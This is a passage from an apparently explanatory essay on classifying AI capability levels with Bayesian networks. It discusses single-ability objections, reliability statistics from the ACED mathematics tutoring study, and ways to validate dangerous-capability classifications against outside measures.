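Evaluators should list the alternative networks before they see the results, so that nobody can choose a network for the level it assigns. If networks that experts consider reasonable assign the system to different levels, evaluators should class it as undetermined until further tasks can distinguish between the networks. In this example, the best next task would be one that needs only A and B, without the suspected extra sub-skill.

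With enough test-takers, researchers can use the data to help choose between networks. They often use information criteria, which reward a network for explaining the results and penalise it for extra parameters. According to Uglanova, few studies have examined which criterion to use in which circumstances.

### The case for a single ability

Measuring sub-skills separately would add little if AI systems differed mainly in one general ability. Models trained with more computing power and better data tend to improve on most benchmarks together. If one score can predict nearly all of a model's results, separate sub-skill classifications mostly give the same information with added noise. Evaluators could then estimate the general ability more precisely from the same tasks and set the threshold on that scale.

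SkillEval's results only partly support this view. A single ability score per model predicted answers to familiar questions better than the 100 skill scores did. But the skill scores still correlated with accuracy on new questions after Arda and colleagues controlled for overall accuracy, so they contained information that a single number missed.

Some frontier models also have uneven abilities. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research projects but failed at the research. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 was better than two larger models at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. These single cases don't show how common such unevenness is.

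A general factor can also look stronger in benchmark data than it is among frontier models. In a constructed example, each of two sub-skills is the sum of a general ability and a separate, unrelated part. Across all models, from very weak to very strong, the general ability has a standard deviation of 1 and each separate part has one of 0.5. The correlation between the sub-skills is

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+0.5^2}=0.80$$

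Frontier models are more alike in general ability than models overall. If the standard deviation of general ability among frontier models is only 0.3, the correlation between the two sub-skills drops to 0.26, and one factor accounts for 63% of the variation in those sub-skills, compared with 90% across all models.

Even if two sub-skills have a correlation of 0.80, knowing a model's level on one leaves a lot of doubt about whether it meets a threshold that requires both. Suppose each sub-skill is normally distributed and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average on both. A model exactly at the threshold on the first sub-skill has only a 25% chance of being above it on the second. The general-factor objection is therefore much stronger against using sub-skills to predict benchmark scores than against using them to assign a capability level.

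Evaluators can test the objection by fitting a single-ability model to the same results and comparing its predictions with the network's on tasks they held back. Tasks that need the sub-skill in doubt are the most informative. If the single-ability model predicts results on these tasks equally well, the evaluators have no evidence that the separate sub-skills help, and they should also report the simpler model's verdict.

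### Comparing the levels with an outside measure

The strongest of the five checks tests whether the classifications agree with a measure that was not used to build or score the network. A study of ACED (Adaptive Content with Evidence-based Diagnosis), a mathematics program, is a useful precedent from education.

Shute, Hansen and Almond (2008), in *You Can't Fatten A Hog by Weighing It*, tested ACED on geometric sequences, in which each number is the previous one times a fixed ratio. The network had one overall proficiency at the top and more specific skills below it, each with three levels. A mathematics expert set the strength of the links between skills. Two experts rated each of the 63 tasks as easy, medium or hard, and these ratings were used as the difficulties in the probability tables. AI evaluators would often have to rely on experts in the same way.

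The study included 268 algebra students at one American high school, from honours classes to special education. The researchers excluded another 22 students, who were learning English, because a teacher had helped them solve problems on the final test. Each session lasted two hours:

1. All students took a 20-minute written test with 25 questions.
2. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. Three groups used different versions of ACED for an hour, and the fourth read material unrelated to mathematics.
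3. All students took a second 20-minute test, with questions matched to the first in skill, difficulty and format.

The three versions differed in whether ACED explained wrong answers and whether it chose each task according to the student's earlier results. The main aim was to find out whether teaching students during a test makes the test worse. It didn't, and students who used ACED learned more than those who only read.

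*Bayesian networks* (Almond, Shute and colleagues, 2009) reports the reliability of the network's scores, where a reliability of 1 means a score contains no random error. Reliability was 0.88 for the overall score and ranged from 0.62 to 0.92 for the scores on specific skills.

A plain count of correct answers on all 63 tasks was as reliable as the network's overall score. The network's advantage was in the specific skills. Six tasks tested whether students could find the common ratio of a sequence. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable a count of correct answers on only those six tasks would be:

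$$\frac{\tfrac{6}{63}\times 0.88}{1+\left(\tfrac{6}{63}-1\right)\times 0.88}\approx 0.41$$

The network's score for the same skill had a reliability of 0.90, because the links between skills let it use evidence from the other 57 tasks. This helps when skills go together, but it can mislead when a system is strong in some skills and weak in others. Strong results on other tasks would raise the estimate for a sub-skill the system lacks, so the score could be very reliable and still wrong.

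The network's overall score correlated at 0.65 with the second written test. Almond and colleagues consider this close to the practical maximum, because the written test's own reliability was about the same. The usual formula, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, gives a somewhat higher limit of about 0.76. The agreement was still good for a network whose probabilities came from experts.

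The written test was only partly independent of ACED, since the same team wrote it to cover the same skills and gave it straight after ACED. The correlation shows that the network ranked students well, but not that its levels were set correctly. Almond and colleagues note that ACED's medium level could be higher or lower than a given American state's standard for "proficient". They add that the correlation is much weaker evidence for using ACED to assess algebra in general.

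To check a classification of a dangerous capability, evaluators could give the system a harmless project that needs the same sub-skills, since they can't ask it to cause the harm. The people judging the results shouldn't know the network's classification. For automated AI research, the project could be a complete paper reviewed by experts. For cybersecurity, it could be a search for unknown flaws in software whose owner has agreed to the test. For biological weapons, beginners could attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with and without the system, and comparing the two groups would show how much it helps.

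Evaluators could also apply the network to an older model's task results from when it was released, then compare the classification with what people later managed to do with that model. An expert panel's judgments are a less independent check if the same experts set the network's probabilities.

All of these comparisons would involve very few systems. A correlation of 0.65 among 150 students has a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.73. Among five AI models, the same correlation would have an interval of −0.54 to 0.97, which is too wide to show even whether the relationship is positive or negative.

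If no system has yet crossed a threshold, evaluators can confirm only "below" verdicts. Suppose five systems get this verdict and outside measures confirm all five. With a uniform prior, the expected share of wrong "below" verdicts is still 1/7, or about 14%. The share of crossings that the network misses remains unknown, because estimating it requires systems that have crossed.
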